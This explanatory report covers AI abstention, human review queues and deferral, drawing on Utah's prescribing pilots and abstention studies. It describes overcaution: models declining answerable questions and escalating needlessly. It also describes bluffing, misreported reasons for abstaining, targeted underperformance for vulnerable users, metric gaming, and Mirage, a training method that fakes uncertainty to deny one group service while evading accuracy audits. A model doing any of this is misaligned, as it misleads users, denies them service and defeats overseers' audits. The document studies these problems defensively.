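The caseworker can go straight to the rule on full-time students and see that the gap is in the guidance, not in the user's question. From the list of searches, someone who knows the guidance may notice that the assistant never tried the official term. Staff also need to be able to search the guidance themselves, because a caseworker who reads only what the assistant found will miss any passage it missed.

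There is no draft here because the model itself returned UNKNOWN. The LOW_CONFIDENCE cases do have drafts, and the agency has to decide whether to show them. A draft saves time, but a caseworker who first reads "Yes, you can claim" may look for a passage that supports it instead of working out the answer. The withheld drafts are also wrong in 12 of 20 cases, so they would point reviewers to a wrong answer more often than a right one.

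The agency could hide the draft until the caseworker has recorded an answer, then show it and ask about any difference. This is slower than editing a draft, but it adds little time with only six such cases a day. A service that hands over hundreds of drafts could instead run a test in which reviewers see the draft in a random half of cases and a second person answers every case without seeing it. If reviewers who saw the drafts repeat the drafts' mistakes more often than those who didn't, the drafts are biasing them.

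### How much work the queue creates

Suppose a caseworker takes six minutes per question.

| Abstention rate | Abstentions | Staff time if all go to people | Left after the automatic steps | Staff time for those |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23% | 230 | 23 hours | 89 | 8.9 hours |
| 29.5% | 295 | 29.5 hours | 154 | 15.4 hours |

The second row assumes that the 65 extra abstentions all concern a new benefit that the guidance doesn't cover yet. Another search can't help with those, so all 65 reach staff. The number of abstentions rises by 28%, but the staff's work rises by 73%. An agency that planned its staffing from the abstention rate alone would have too few people.

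If staff have ten hours a day for this work, they can handle 100 cases a day. That is enough for the usual 89, although random variation would push the number above 100 on about one day in ten. At the higher rate, the backlog grows by 54 cases a day. After ten working days, the backlog is 540 cases and a new question waits more than a working week for a reply.

The agency can respond in several reasonable ways. It can look for repeated questions first, since one new page of guidance may answer all 65 questions about a new benefit. It can answer eligibility questions before questions about forms, because a late answer may cost someone a payment. It can move staff from other work. It can also have the assistant say that it can't answer and give a phone number, which shifts some of the work to the phone line but avoids giving anyone a false answer.

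Lowering the threshold is easier than any of these because it only requires changing a number, but it would achieve very little. Only 20 of the 230 abstentions are due to the score, and the stronger model already answers 14 of those, 12 of them correctly. If the agency removed the threshold, the first model would answer all 20 and get 12 wrong. Staff would save 36 minutes a day, but users would receive ten more wrong answers.

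To clear the backlog, someone would also have to loosen the criteria for UNKNOWN so that the assistant answered the 63 usual NO_EVIDENCE cases and the 65 new ones. The guidance leaves at least 125 of those 128 questions unsettled. Wrong answers would rise from 86 a day to more than 200.

This is dangerous because everything the team normally watches would improve. The queue would clear and coverage would go up, while the wrong answers would come to light months later as complaints, if at all. A lower threshold is sometimes justified, because a staff shortage makes each review more expensive, and the agency's cost rule then supports answering at a lower confidence. But someone should make that decision openly, with the expected number of extra errors written next to the hours saved, and staff should grade a sample of the answers that the lower threshold lets through.

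### Learning to defer

A confidence threshold is based only on how likely the model is to be right. It therefore passes cases to people when the model is likely to get them wrong, even if people are just as likely to get them wrong.

In a published demonstration for financial firms, Amazon Web Services (AWS) had Llama 3 8B answer multiple-choice questions on marketing, management, sociology and econometrics. The system used conformal prediction and marked a question for human review if more than one option remained plausible. About 40% of ordinary questions went to review. The share rose to 58.6% in a batch where about a third of the questions were hard, but AWS had chosen those hard questions because the model had low confidence on them, so the selection itself raised the review rate.

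The model's first choice was right on 54% to 60% of the ordinary questions marked for review, and on 41% of those in the harder batch. Review is worthwhile only if reviewers are right more often than that, and the demonstration didn't include any reviewers. Terms such as "GARCH" and "coefficient" appeared only in the questions the model was unsure of. A reviewer without training in econometrics might well do worse than the model on those questions.

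Learning to defer compares the two. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, train a classifier together with a rejector, using a sample of the expert's past decisions. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) sets the problem out formally. A model that chooses among n labels gets one more, label n + 1, which means "defer to the expert". A wrong prediction costs 1. Deferring costs

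c = α × (1 if the expert is wrong, otherwise 0) + β,

where α is the weight of an expert's mistake and β is the cost of asking. Let p be the model's chance of being right and q the expert's. The expected loss is 1 − p for predicting and α(1 − q) + β for deferring. If a mistake is equally bad whoever makes it, α is 1, and the model should defer when

q − p > β.

With the benefits agency's costs, β is 0.2. Suppose the assistant is 70% likely to be right about each of two questions. The first requires counting weeks under three overlapping rules, and caseworkers get 78% of such questions right. The second is about an emergency payment that depends on local practice, and caseworkers get 98% of those right. An 80% confidence threshold would send both questions to staff. Under the rule above, the assistant should pass on only the second, because caseworkers are 28 points more accurate than the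 assistant on that kind of question but only 8 points more accurate on the first.

When developers train a model to defer cases to people, its error count is hard to minimise directly because it jumps between 0 and 1, so they minimise a smoother "surrogate" loss instead. The surrogate is consistent if minimising it, with enough data, leads to the best possible deferral rule. Mozannar and Sontag introduced a consistent surrogate that generalises cross-entropy, the loss most classifiers already use.

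The best-known medical example is CoDoC, a system that Google DeepMind (2023) developed with Google Research. It learns from past cases when to accept an AI model's reading of a medical image and when to rely on clinicians. In UK breast screening, two specialists normally read each scan, with arbitration if they disagree. Compared with this process, CoDoC reduced false positives by 25% at the same rate of missed cancers and cut clinicians' workload by 66%. These results come from existing records, not from clinical use.

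Screening programmes have the data this method requires, because they record an AI score, a clinician's opinion and an eventual diagnosis for the same patient. A benefits desk usually doesn't have such data, because nobody asks caseworkers to answer questions that the assistant has already answered. To estimate q, the agency would have to send a random sample of questions to both caseworkers and the assistant and have somebody else grade the answers. If it has only a few caseworkers, a table of how often staff and the assistant are right about each benefit would probably be enough.

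The standard theory also treats the expert as a fixed predictor, but caseworkers get tired, learn new rules and fall behind. Recent research has begun to drop this assumption. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) concerns experts who change over time, and *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) concerns language models that share a congested group of experts. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) covers the choice among several experts, some of which could be specialised language models, but leaves more extensive testing in real settings to future work. So far, the mathematical theory is much more developed than the evidence from working review teams.

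A deferral rule can make reviewers' decisions worse. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of the Same*, found that standard methods may defer a disproportionate share of the rarer categories when the data are unbalanced. They then had 226 people classify deferred items, varying the mix of categories between groups, and concluded that a skewed mix can trigger biases that lead to poorer decisions. If almost every eligibility question that reaches a caseworker ends in "no", the caseworker may start to expect "no". Adding some ordinary questions to the queue might counter this and would also supply the comparison data that the desk lacks.

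### Uncertain cases, every case or a random sample

"Human review" can mean very different things. These are three versions for the benefits desk on a normal day:

| What staff review | Cases | Staff time | Wrong answers among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstentions left after the automatic steps | 89 | 8.9 hours | 0 |
| A random 5% of the 770 first answers | about 39 | 3.9 hours | about 4 |
| All 770 first answers | 770 | 77 hours | 86 |

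Reviewing the abstentions gets more people an answer, but it can't catch any of the 86 wrong answers, because the assistant's confidence in those was high enough for them to go to users. Reviewing a random sample of answers won't catch many of them, but its purpose is to estimate the error rate. Protecting every user would require reviewing every answer before it goes out, which few services could sustain for long.

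### Utah's prescribing pilots

Two medical pilot programs in Utah are designed to use all three, though sampling starts only in the last phase. The state lets companies test AI products that its professional rules would otherwise block. Since January 2026, Doctronic has been testing a system that renews prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days if a clinician wrote the original.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) requires Doctronic's system to pass a request to a physician if the case exceeds agreed limits on complexity, the information conflicts, or the patient may have a problem with the medicine. For example, the system must do this if a newer prescription on record has a different dose. Patients can ask for a human review at any point, and pharmacists can send any renewal back. If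 the system can't match the name on the label to the patient, it gives the patient a technical support address, so these failures don't add to the physicians' queue.

Under the agreement, physicians also check every renewal for the first 250 patients before it reaches a pharmacy, and every renewal for the next 1,000 patients afterwards. After that, they check 5–10% of renewals a month. The state has since made the first step stricter. Each group of medicines now needs its own 250 prescriptions before it can move to the next step, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

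The state published results from the first five months, when physicians were still reviewing everything. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated 28%. The reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the recommendations and 69% of the escalations. Scaled to 1,000 requests, that gives:

| | Physician agreed | Physician disagreed |
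|---|---|---|
| System recommended renewal | 655 | 65 |
| System escalated | 193 | 87 |

In the 87 cases, the physician thought the escalation was overcautious. In the other 65, the physician wanted more information before renewing, such as a laboratory result. The system did not mark those 65 as uncertain, so a review of only uncertain cases would have missed them. With the final phase's 5–10% sample, physicians would see roughly three to six of the 65.

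In the spring, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported on its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page that Doctronic had rated its cases of disagreement as ranging from no risk to minor-to-moderate risk, and that the office knew of no serious safety incidents. The company's own rating is limited evidence, but it suggests that most of the 65 were not dangerous.

The 91% is well below the figure reported at launch, when Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) cited company data in which the system matched doctors more than 99% of the time. That figure may come from a study that Doctronic cited in its proposal, in which the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care consultations. Renewing a long-term medicine is a different task, so the urgent-care results don't carry over to it.

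Utah accepts overcaution in a new system. Its agreements require companies to treat an escalation as the tool working correctly, and the office says it writes them so that a company gains nothing by escalating less. Vendors of customer-service chatbots can have the opposite incentive. If an operator pays its vendor for every conversation that never reaches a person, the vendor earns as much from a customer who gives up as from one who gets an answer. A low handover rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the operator also counts people who left without an answer or came back with the same question.

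Another company, Nolla Health, began a pilot in October 2026 in which an AI issues first-time acne prescriptions. Patients scan their faces with an app, and the system chooses among eight creams and gels. According to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026), every prescription for the first 100 patients is reviewed before it goes out. Prescriptions for the next 400 patients are reviewed weekly after they go out, and then at least 10% are checked monthly.

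According to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), Nolla's system can move to a later phase only if it agrees with the reviewing physicians at least 95% of the time and misses no "hard stops", meaning patients who don't qualify for the drug and need a physician immediately. Doctronic's 91% would not meet the first requirement. The second is less strict than it sounds, because 100 patients may include few hard stops. If there were ten and the system caught them all, its true miss rate could still be as high as 26%, using the usual 95% confidence limit.

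### Whether reviewers catch errors

Utah's figures measure agreement, which is weak evidence of how many errors reviewers catch, because a physician who approved everything without reading it would agree with every recommendation to renew.

The physicians also disagreed with each other. When the first asked for more information, a second reviewed the case and usually thought the information unnecessary. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that at least one of the two approved 97% of the recommended renewals. This figure favors the system because only cases the first physician had questioned got a second opinion, which could raise the approval rate but not lower it. Second physicians might have questioned some of the approvals if they had checked those too. Fierce Healthcare also notes that the sample was small and that Doctronic's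 own physicians reviewed the cases, though the state has started an independent review.

Another weakness is that the physicians judged whether a renewal was appropriate from the information the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask about a new symptom, the reviewer had no sign that anything was missing. The American College of Physicians (ACP) argues in a joint letter to the state's medical licensing board that a refill request can be a chance to notice that a patient is getting worse, and that agreement rates alone don't establish that the system is safe to use without a physician.

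A service can directly measure how well its reviewers catch errors by giving them cases with known errors. The benefits agency could put 50 wrong drafts into the queue over a few months, such as one that gives the heating payment as last winter's £300 instead of this year's £320. If caseworkers corrected 40, they would be catching about 80% of such errors, give or take 11 points. Some of the planted drafts should be based on an incomplete set of passages, to test whether caseworkers look beyond what the assistant found. The agency must also make sure that no planted draft reaches a user.

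### Using reviewed cases to improve the system

If a caseworker's answer goes only to the person who asked, the assistant will abstain the next time someone asks the same question. Suppose 12 of the 63 daily NO_EVIDENCE cases concern part-time students. One new passage in the guidance would let the assistant answer them and save staff 72 minutes a day. Even if writing and approving the passage took six hours, the agency would recover that time within a working week.

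A caseworker's reply should still go through approval before it is added to the guidance. A mistake in the reply affects one person, but once it is in the guidance, the assistant will cite it to everyone who asks. The new passage also needs an owner and a date, or it may stay in place after the rule changes.

Reviewed cases can also serve as labelled data if staff record the right answer and whether the assistant was right to abstain. Difficult cases make good examples for the UNKNOWN criteria. Reviewed cases alone are a poor basis for setting the threshold, because they include only questions on which the assistant abstained. The agency also needs the random sample of answers to find cases where the assistant answered when it should have abstained.

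Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can tune its system to approve more renewals, based on the escalations that physicians found overcautious. That is a sensible use of the data, but each of those judgements came from one physician, and in this pilot a second physician often reversed the first. It would be safer to have two physicians judge each escalation independently before loosening a rule, and then to check that the new version still escalates the cases both agreed it should. Doctronic would also need to measure the agreement rates again, since the published rates are for the system before the change.

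## What a near-zero or a high abstention rate shows

Reading cases by hand takes time, so an operator may watch only the abstention rate. A very low rate can suggest that the system is bluffing, and a very high rate can suggest that it is too cautious, but both conclusions depend on how many of the incoming questions it could have answered.

### A near-zero rate

Suppose the benefits assistant abstained on 1% of its questions instead of 23%. The argument that it was bluffing would go like this:

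1. The guidance doesn't settle 200 of the 1,000 questions that arrive each day.
2. The assistant abstains on 10 questions a day.
3. Even if all 10 are among the 200, the assistant answers the other 190.
4. It should abstain on any question that the guidance doesn't settle, so it bluffs at least 190 times a day.

If u is the share of questions that are unanswerable and a is the share on which the system abstains, then unanswerable questions that the system answers anyway make up at least u − a of all questions.

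Step 1 needs evidence. Kirichenko and colleagues illustrate unanswerable questions with one about how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 milligrams per kilogram, without the dog's weight. Test sets show that such questions exist, but because researchers choose the contents, the sets can't show how many a particular service will receive. The agency can find out by having staff read a random sample of real questions with the guidance open. If 40 out of 200 are unanswerable, u is 20%, give or take 5.5 percentage points. Even at the low end of that range, an assistant that abstained on 1% of questions would answer at least 135 unanswerable questions a day.

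A judge model can label a much larger sample, but its mistakes distort the result. *AI Evals*, hamel.dev's guide to testing AI products, recommends checking a judge against human labels to see how many real cases it catches and how many false alarms it raises. Suppose 20% of questions are unanswerable, and the judge flags 90% of those and 5% of the answerable ones. It would flag 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 5%, or 22%, of all questions. To recover the true share, the agency subtracts the false-alarm rate from the flagged share and divides by the difference between the judge's two rates: (22% − 5%) / (90% − 5%) = 20%.

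Step 2 can also be wrong, because the log misses any abstention that the model labels ANSWERED. And if a router diverts unanswerable questions before they reach the model, u is lower for the model than for the whole service.

A near-zero rate is sometimes right. Suppose the agency also has a tool that takes a postcode and returns the address of the nearest office. Its table covers every postcode in the country, and software rejects invalid postcodes. Because u is practically zero, almost any abstention is a fault. The tool should still be able to return UNKNOWN, because a new postcode may come into use before anyone updates the table.

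Chatbots rarely abstain on questions about the news. For the European Broadcasting Union's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 public broadcasters assessed answers from four assistants. According to a summary by Radiodays Europe, the assistants declined fewer than 1% of questions, while about 20% of answers had accuracy problems. One assistant named Pope Francis as the current pope weeks after Leo XIV had succeeded him. That question has an answer, so this is bluffing only by the broader standard, under which a system should abstain whenever its answer would be wrong.

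NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) tested ten chatbots on false claims in the news. Between August 2024 and August 2025, the share of prompts that got no answer fell from 31% to 0%, and the share that got an answer repeating the false claim rose from 18% to 35%. If all other answers debunked the claim, the share of prompts that got a debunk also rose, from 51% to 65%. Among only the prompts that got an answer, the share of answers repeating the false claim rose from 26% to 35%, a smaller increase than the headline suggests.

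The lower abstention rate can't explain all of that increase. NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* found 5% non-responses and 20% false claims across 11 chatbots. A month later, non-responses had fallen by 5 points, but false claims had risen by 15. The chatbots had also started searching the web, and NewsGuard tests different claims from month to month. Newer results look better. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) found that chatbots and AI search summaries both debunked false narratives most of the time, and that chatbots did so more often.

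A system with a moderate overall abstention rate can also have categories of question on which it never abstains. *Abstention Errors and Segment Support in CUAD* (2026) examines a system that extracts clauses from contracts. The system returned at least one passage for 45% of the 2,938 questions where the contract had no matching clause. In six categories it did so for every such question, including all 95 about non-disparagement clauses. In at least three of the six, the system had fallen back on its lowest possible threshold, so it had almost no chance to abstain.

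### A high rate

The same arithmetic applies to a high abstention rate. If the benefits assistant abstained on 60% of its questions and the guidance left only 20% unsettled, at least 40% of all questions would be answerable ones that it declined. To call this overcaution, the agency also has to show that the assistant would have answered those questions correctly.

A high abstention rate may be justified. For example, in the week after the government announces a new benefit, more than half of the questions might be about it, and the guidance might not have a page on it yet. A weak model may also be right to decline nearly every question, as MiniCPM5-1B did on factual recall.

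Ling, Liu and colleagues report clearer evidence of overcaution in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025). They gave three models 1,000 logic problems, each with a conclusion that was definitely true or false. When they added "Unknown" as a third option, the models chose it 34.5% of the time on average, and accuracy fell by about 20 points. GPT-5.4-nano chose it for 69% of the problems in one of the two sets. Adding the option to ordinary multiple-choice questions made little difference.

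Ling and colleagues then removed the option to abstain and asked the declined questions again. The models got about 66% right, but guessing alone would get 50%. If a model could work out a share k of the answers and guessed the rest, it would get k + (1 − k)/2 right, which equals 66% when k is 32%. So in about a third of the abstentions, rather than two-thirds, the model seems to have withheld an answer it could work out.

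The models chose a third option almost as often when it was a random word such as "Cerulean" as when it meant uncertainty. Ling and colleagues conclude that the extra option triggers abstention whatever it means. But one model wrote that it was using "Cerulean" as a placeholder for uncertainty, so the models may instead have inferred the option's purpose. Either way, an operator can raise the abstention rate just by adding an option.

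The models also gave unreliable reasons. When Ling and colleagues asked the models whether they had been unable to solve a problem or the problem had been unanswerable, they answered "unanswerable" at least 94.6% of the time, though every problem had an answer. The benefits agency should therefore not treat NO_EVIDENCE as proof that the guidance has a gap.

Abstaining more often doesn't always remove the worst answers. In *Dissociating Answerability from Extraction in LLM Question Answering over Radiology Reports* (2026), adding an example of an unanswerable question to the prompt led 13 models to decline 272 answerable questions that they had answered before, mostly reasonably. Those earlier answers had an average score of 0.70 out of 1 for overlap with the reference answer, compared with 0.75 for the questions the models still answered, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

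### Splitting the rate into two parts

The overall rate combines two very different numbers. Let s be the abstention rate on unanswerable questions, which should be high, and o the abstention rate on answerable ones, which should be low. Then

a = u·s + (1 − u)·o.

For the benefits assistant, that is 0.2 × 75% + 0.8 × 10% = 23%. Other systems could reach the same rate on the same questions:

| | s | o | Abstention rate | Unanswerable questions answered | Answerable questions declined |
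|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better system | 95% | 5% | 23% | 10 | 40 |
| Current assistant | 75% | 10% | 23% | 50 | 80 |
| Worse system | 35% | 20% | 23% | 130 | 160 |

If all three get 5% of their answers to answerable questions wrong, the better system gives 48 wrong answers a day, the current assistant 86 and the worse system 162. At the agency's costs of 10 units for a wrong answer and 2 for an abstention, their daily totals are 940, 1,320 and 2,080 units.

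Even when u, the share of questions that are unanswerable, is known to be 20%, an overall abstention rate of 23% leaves a wide range for o, the abstention rate on answerable questions. It could be anywhere from 3.75%, if the system abstains on every unanswerable question, to 28.75%, if it abstains on none of them. The overall rate is conclusive only near the extremes. If it is 1%, for example, then s, the abstention rate on unanswerable questions, can't be above 5%.

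Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, measured both parts for eight recent models. They wrote 194 multiple-choice questions from Arctic research papers, each in two versions. One version included the correct answer, and the other replaced it with a wrong one. Both had an option to abstain. These are the results for six of the models:

| | Abstained, answer present (o) | Abstained, answer removed (s) | Difference in points |
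|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5.6 Terra | 0.0% | 1.5% | 1.5 |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol | 0.2% | 2.1% | 1.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.4% | 10.3% | 3.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36.1% | 46.9% | 10.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 48.5% | 51.0% | 2.5 |
| ChatGPT Astra | 63.0% | 74.1% | 11.1 |

ChatGPT 5.6 Terra picked a wrong answer almost every time there was no right one, which fits the argument about near-zero rates. Claude Sonnet 5 abstained more often overall than Claude Fable 5.1, but whether the right answer was available made less difference to its abstention rate. Of the eight models, only Fable 5.1 and Astra showed a difference that remained statistically significant after correction for testing eight models.

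The small differences may not reflect poor judgement, because the models had no documents to consult, and a model that has never encountered a finding has the same reason to abstain from both versions of the question. Wilcox and colleagues also didn't make the models answer the questions they had declined, so it is unclear how much of Astra's 63% was overcaution. Judging by its published scores, Astra was right about nine times in ten when the right answer was present and it answered. No Arctic specialist checked the questions, so some may be faulty.

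### Measuring both parts

A probe set is a fixed set of questions, each known to be answerable or unanswerable, that an operator runs regularly. The hamel.dev guide suggests roughly equal numbers of each but puts more weight on varied, difficult questions than on the exact ratio. The agency should report s and o separately, because a combined score on a balanced set would be 50% both for an assistant that always abstained and for one that never abstained but got every answerable question right.

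How many questions it needs depends on the precision it wants. These are 95% margins of error, in percentage points, if the true values are 75% and 10%:

| Questions of each kind | Margin for s | Margin for o |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | ±12 | ±8 |
| 100 | ±8 | ±6 |
| 300 | ±5 | ±3 |
| 1,000 | ±3 | ±2 |

A hundred questions of each type is easily enough to tell the current assistant from the worse system in the earlier table. For a closer comparison, 300 of each is reasonable. Running the same 100 questions three times gives less information than running 300 different ones, because a question that is hard once is usually hard again. Wilcox and colleagues ran every question three times but calculated their margins of error from the number of questions, not the number of replies.

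A probe set measures the assistant's performance only on the questions in the set. If the assistant nearly always spots a question about parking but often misses a gap in the housing rules, a set full of parking questions will make s look too high. So the agency also needs to grade real traffic, both answers and abstentions.

Suppose staff take 200 random answers and 200 random abstentions, and check whether the guidance settles each question. They find that 13 of the answers and 130 of the abstentions were to unanswerable questions. Because the assistant answers 77% of questions and abstains on 23%, the agency weights the two samples accordingly:

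- Unanswerable and answered: 77% × 13/200 = 5% of all questions.
- Unanswerable and declined: 23% × 130/200 = 15%.
- Answerable and declined: 23% × 70/200 = 8%.

So u is 5% + 15% = 20%, s is 15/20 = 75%, and o is 8/80 = 10%. At six minutes a case, the work takes 40 hours.

The margin of error is about 2 points for o and 10 for s. Most of the uncertainty in s comes from the 13 unanswerable questions among the answers, since a few more or fewer would change the estimate a lot. Grading more answers than abstentions would therefore help. With 400 answers and 100 abstentions, the margin for s drops to between 7 and 8 points, and the margin for o stays under 3.

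To separate overcaution from sensible caution, the agency also has to run the declined questions again with abstention switched off. From the results of such a rerun, Pan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?*, estimate a "Refusal Index", the correlation between how likely a model is to decline a question and how likely it is to get it wrong. (By refusal they mean abstention.)

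At best, the current assistant would get 76 of its 230 declined questions right and 154 wrong. The worse system would get about 152 right and 78 wrong. Both systems have an abstention rate of 23%, and both would be wrong on 24% of all questions if they answered everything. By this method, however, the index is about 0.8 for the current assistant and 0.2 for the worse system.

Together, s and o also suggest what to fix. If both are low, the assistant guesses too freely, and stricter criteria or a higher threshold should help. If both are high, it is too cautious, and the agency can loosen the criteria or lower the threshold. If s is low and o is high, moving the threshold reduces one error but increases the other, so the assistant needs a better way to tell the questions apart, such as better search or clearer criteria. The model may already contain the information it needs to do this. *Answering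 the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models internally distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones but often fail to abstain.

### Different rates for different groups

Even s and o are averages. Suppose 200 of the agency's daily questions come from people who write less fluent English, and that these results add up to the assistant's usual totals:

| | Fluent English | Less fluent English | Everyone |
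|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Abstained on unanswerable questions | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Abstained on answerable questions | 6% | 25% | 10% |
| Abstention rate | 20% | 35% | 23% |
| Selective error rate | 10% | 17% | 11% |

Less fluent writers with answerable questions are four times as likely as more fluent writers to get no answer, and the answers they do get are less reliable. The agency could not detect either problem from the overall 23% abstention rate.

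Raising a confidence threshold can widen accuracy gaps between groups. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) trained classifiers on five datasets and gradually raised the threshold. On MultiNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, answering only half of the examples instead of all of them raised accuracy from 65% to 75% for the worst-served group and from 77% to 95% for the next-worst. On CelebA, where the task was to identify hair colour in photographs, accuracy for the worst-served group fell as the classifier abstained more.

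This happens when a model is confidently wrong. Doctors often treat fluid around the lungs with a chest tube, for example, so a model may learn to detect the tube in an X-ray instead of the fluid. It can then classify a patient who has fluid but no tube as healthy, with high confidence. A higher threshold removes low-confidence answers, including some correct ones, and leaves the confident mistakes. Jones and colleagues got much better results from models trained to be about equally accurate for every group before any abstention, though this training requires developers to know which group each training example belongs to.

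These were image and text classifiers from before today's chatbots, but recent work describes the same difficulty. *The Margin Knows the Background* (Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta, 2026) found that on one set of bird photographs, the gap in coverage between groups was 2.5 to 5.5 times larger with one confidence score than with another. The score with the smaller gap led to more errors overall. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) notes that if every group is guaranteed the same maximum error rate, a group with more errors will receive fewer answers. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) argues that passing unanswered cases to people doesn't make the system neutral, because a model's uncertainty is often concentrated in groups that were rare in its training data.

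A language model's abstention rate may also depend on what users reveal about themselves. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) put short user biographies before questions about science and common misconceptions. Claude 3 Opus declined almost 11% of the questions when the biography described a foreign user with little education and weak English, compared with 3.6% with no biography. GPT-4 and Llama 3 8B showed no such increase, although their accuracy also fell for some of the less educated users.

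Some of Claude's replies sounded like ordinary abstentions. In one, it said it couldn't give "a confident answer to this question based on the background you shared". It had answered the same kinds of questions correctly for other users, so logging this reply as low confidence would be misleading. However, most of the biographies were invented and somewhat exaggerated, as Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge, and few people introduce themselves to a chatbot this way.

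Newer studies disagree about whether stating an identity affects refusals. *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (2026) found no refusals in two models that gave career advice to eight identity groups, although the tone of the advice varied. This is limited evidence of equal treatment because each group had only 30 prompts, and zero refusals in 30 is compatible with a true rate of almost 10%. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) found that refusals depended on the identity a user declared. When the prompts conveyed the same background only through dialect, refusals dropped to nearly zero.

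The evidence about language itself is more consistent. *More Capable, Less Faithful* (2026) tested multilingual models with a prompt that invited them to flag unsolvable mathematics problems. The models flagged these about equally often in English, French and Greek (s), but wrongly declined more of the solvable ones in French and Greek (o). The prompt mattered, since two of the models had done better in Greek than in English without the invitation.

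Abstention can be rare overall but concentrated in a few languages. *HealMed* (2026) tested four models on 400 open-ended medical questions in each of nine languages. GPT-4o declined to answer 16 times (0.44%), 14 of them in Swahili or Zulu. GPT-5.4 declined 0.06% of the time, and Gemini 3 Flash never declined.

Answers can also get worse without any change in the abstention rate. According to *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025), models that answered a question correctly in standard American English were 7 to 20 points less accurate on one test when the same question was in Singaporean or African American English. *Lost in Translation* (Zhou, Lin and Jurgens, 2026) covered writing tasks rather than factual questions and found lower-quality responses to less fluent prompts across 34 models.

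The benefits agency can test for such gaps by having people rewrite questions from its probe set the way its users write. The rule about part-time students is the same however someone phrases the question, so any difference in the status or the answer is due to the wording. Real speakers would be better for this than a language model, because models produce unrealistic text in less common languages and dialects, according to hamel.dev.

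### When the rate becomes a target

A manager who wants more people to get answers might tell the team to bring the abstention rate below 15%. The quickest way to meet that target is to answer 80 of the 230 questions the assistant now declines. If the team picks them without regard to the evidence, about 52 will be unanswerable, and users will get roughly 26 more right answers and 54 more wrong ones.

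A target for more caution has the same flaw. To raise abstention from 23% to 30%, the team could withhold 70 answers at random, which would prevent about 8 wrong answers and lose 62 right ones. In practice, it would probably add a line about caution to the prompt. Pan and colleagues tested four system prompts that varied in caution. For five models on SimpleQA, the most cautious prompt raised the abstention rate by an average of 0.98 on a normalised scale, while the Refusal Index rose by only 0.07. The average change in the index was small partly because rises and falls cancelled out. The average absolute change was 0.18, and for Gemma 3 12B it was 0.42. Changing the wording therefore affects the index, but much less than it affects the abstention rate.

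A team can also meet a target abstention rate by changing only the labels, for instance by hedging an answer instead of declining, or by moving abstentions into a category that the rate doesn't include.

A safer target would be the total penalty for wrong answers and abstentions, with s and o published alongside it. Even then, a team that tunes the assistant on the probe questions will eventually improve the score more than the service. For example, if every unanswerable question in the set is one with its passage removed, the assistant may learn to abstain whenever it receives little text. Someone outside the team should keep part of the set private and regularly add new questions from real traffic.

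### Faking uncertainty to deny service

An operator might also want the system to abstain on certain people. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) describes a lender that wants to avoid a particular group without openly rejecting anyone. It labels those applicants "uncertain" and sends them through a slow review with demanding paperwork. Many give up, and a regulator who counts only rejections would not notice.

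To prove that this is feasible, they built a training method called Mirage. It trains a model normally on most cases, but for the targeted group it pushes the confidence down while keeping the correct label on top. With C possible labels, it aims for a probability of

ε + (1 − ε)/C

for the correct label and (1 − ε)/C for each of the others. With two labels and ε = 0.2, that is 60% and 40%. If the lender reviews every case below 80% confidence, everyone in the group goes to review.

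One experiment targeted people under 35 with credit scores below 600 who were seeking home-improvement loans. The model's accuracy on this group was 94% both before and after the change, so an accuracy audit would find nothing wrong. The group made up only about 2% of the data, so the overall abstention rate could rise by at most about 2 percentage points.

A calibration check reveals the manipulation, because the model assigns 60% confidence to predictions that are right far more often than that. An auditor runs the model on a reference set, sorts the predictions into bands by confidence and compares each band's average confidence with its accuracy. In the loan experiment, the average gap between confidence and accuracy across all bands rose from 1 to 3 percentage points, and the gap in the targeted band was 11 points.

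The operator could still cheat by handing the auditor false scores. Rabanser and colleagues prevent this with a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that lets the operator prove the scores came from its actual model without revealing the model. The proof takes 0.42 seconds per case for the small loan model, but about 333 seconds for one of their image models. At that speed, 1,000 cases would take almost four days, and language models are far larger.

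The audit also has to include enough people from the targeted group, or it will miss the gap. A gap gives the auditor a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove bad intent, because models can be badly calibrated by accident.

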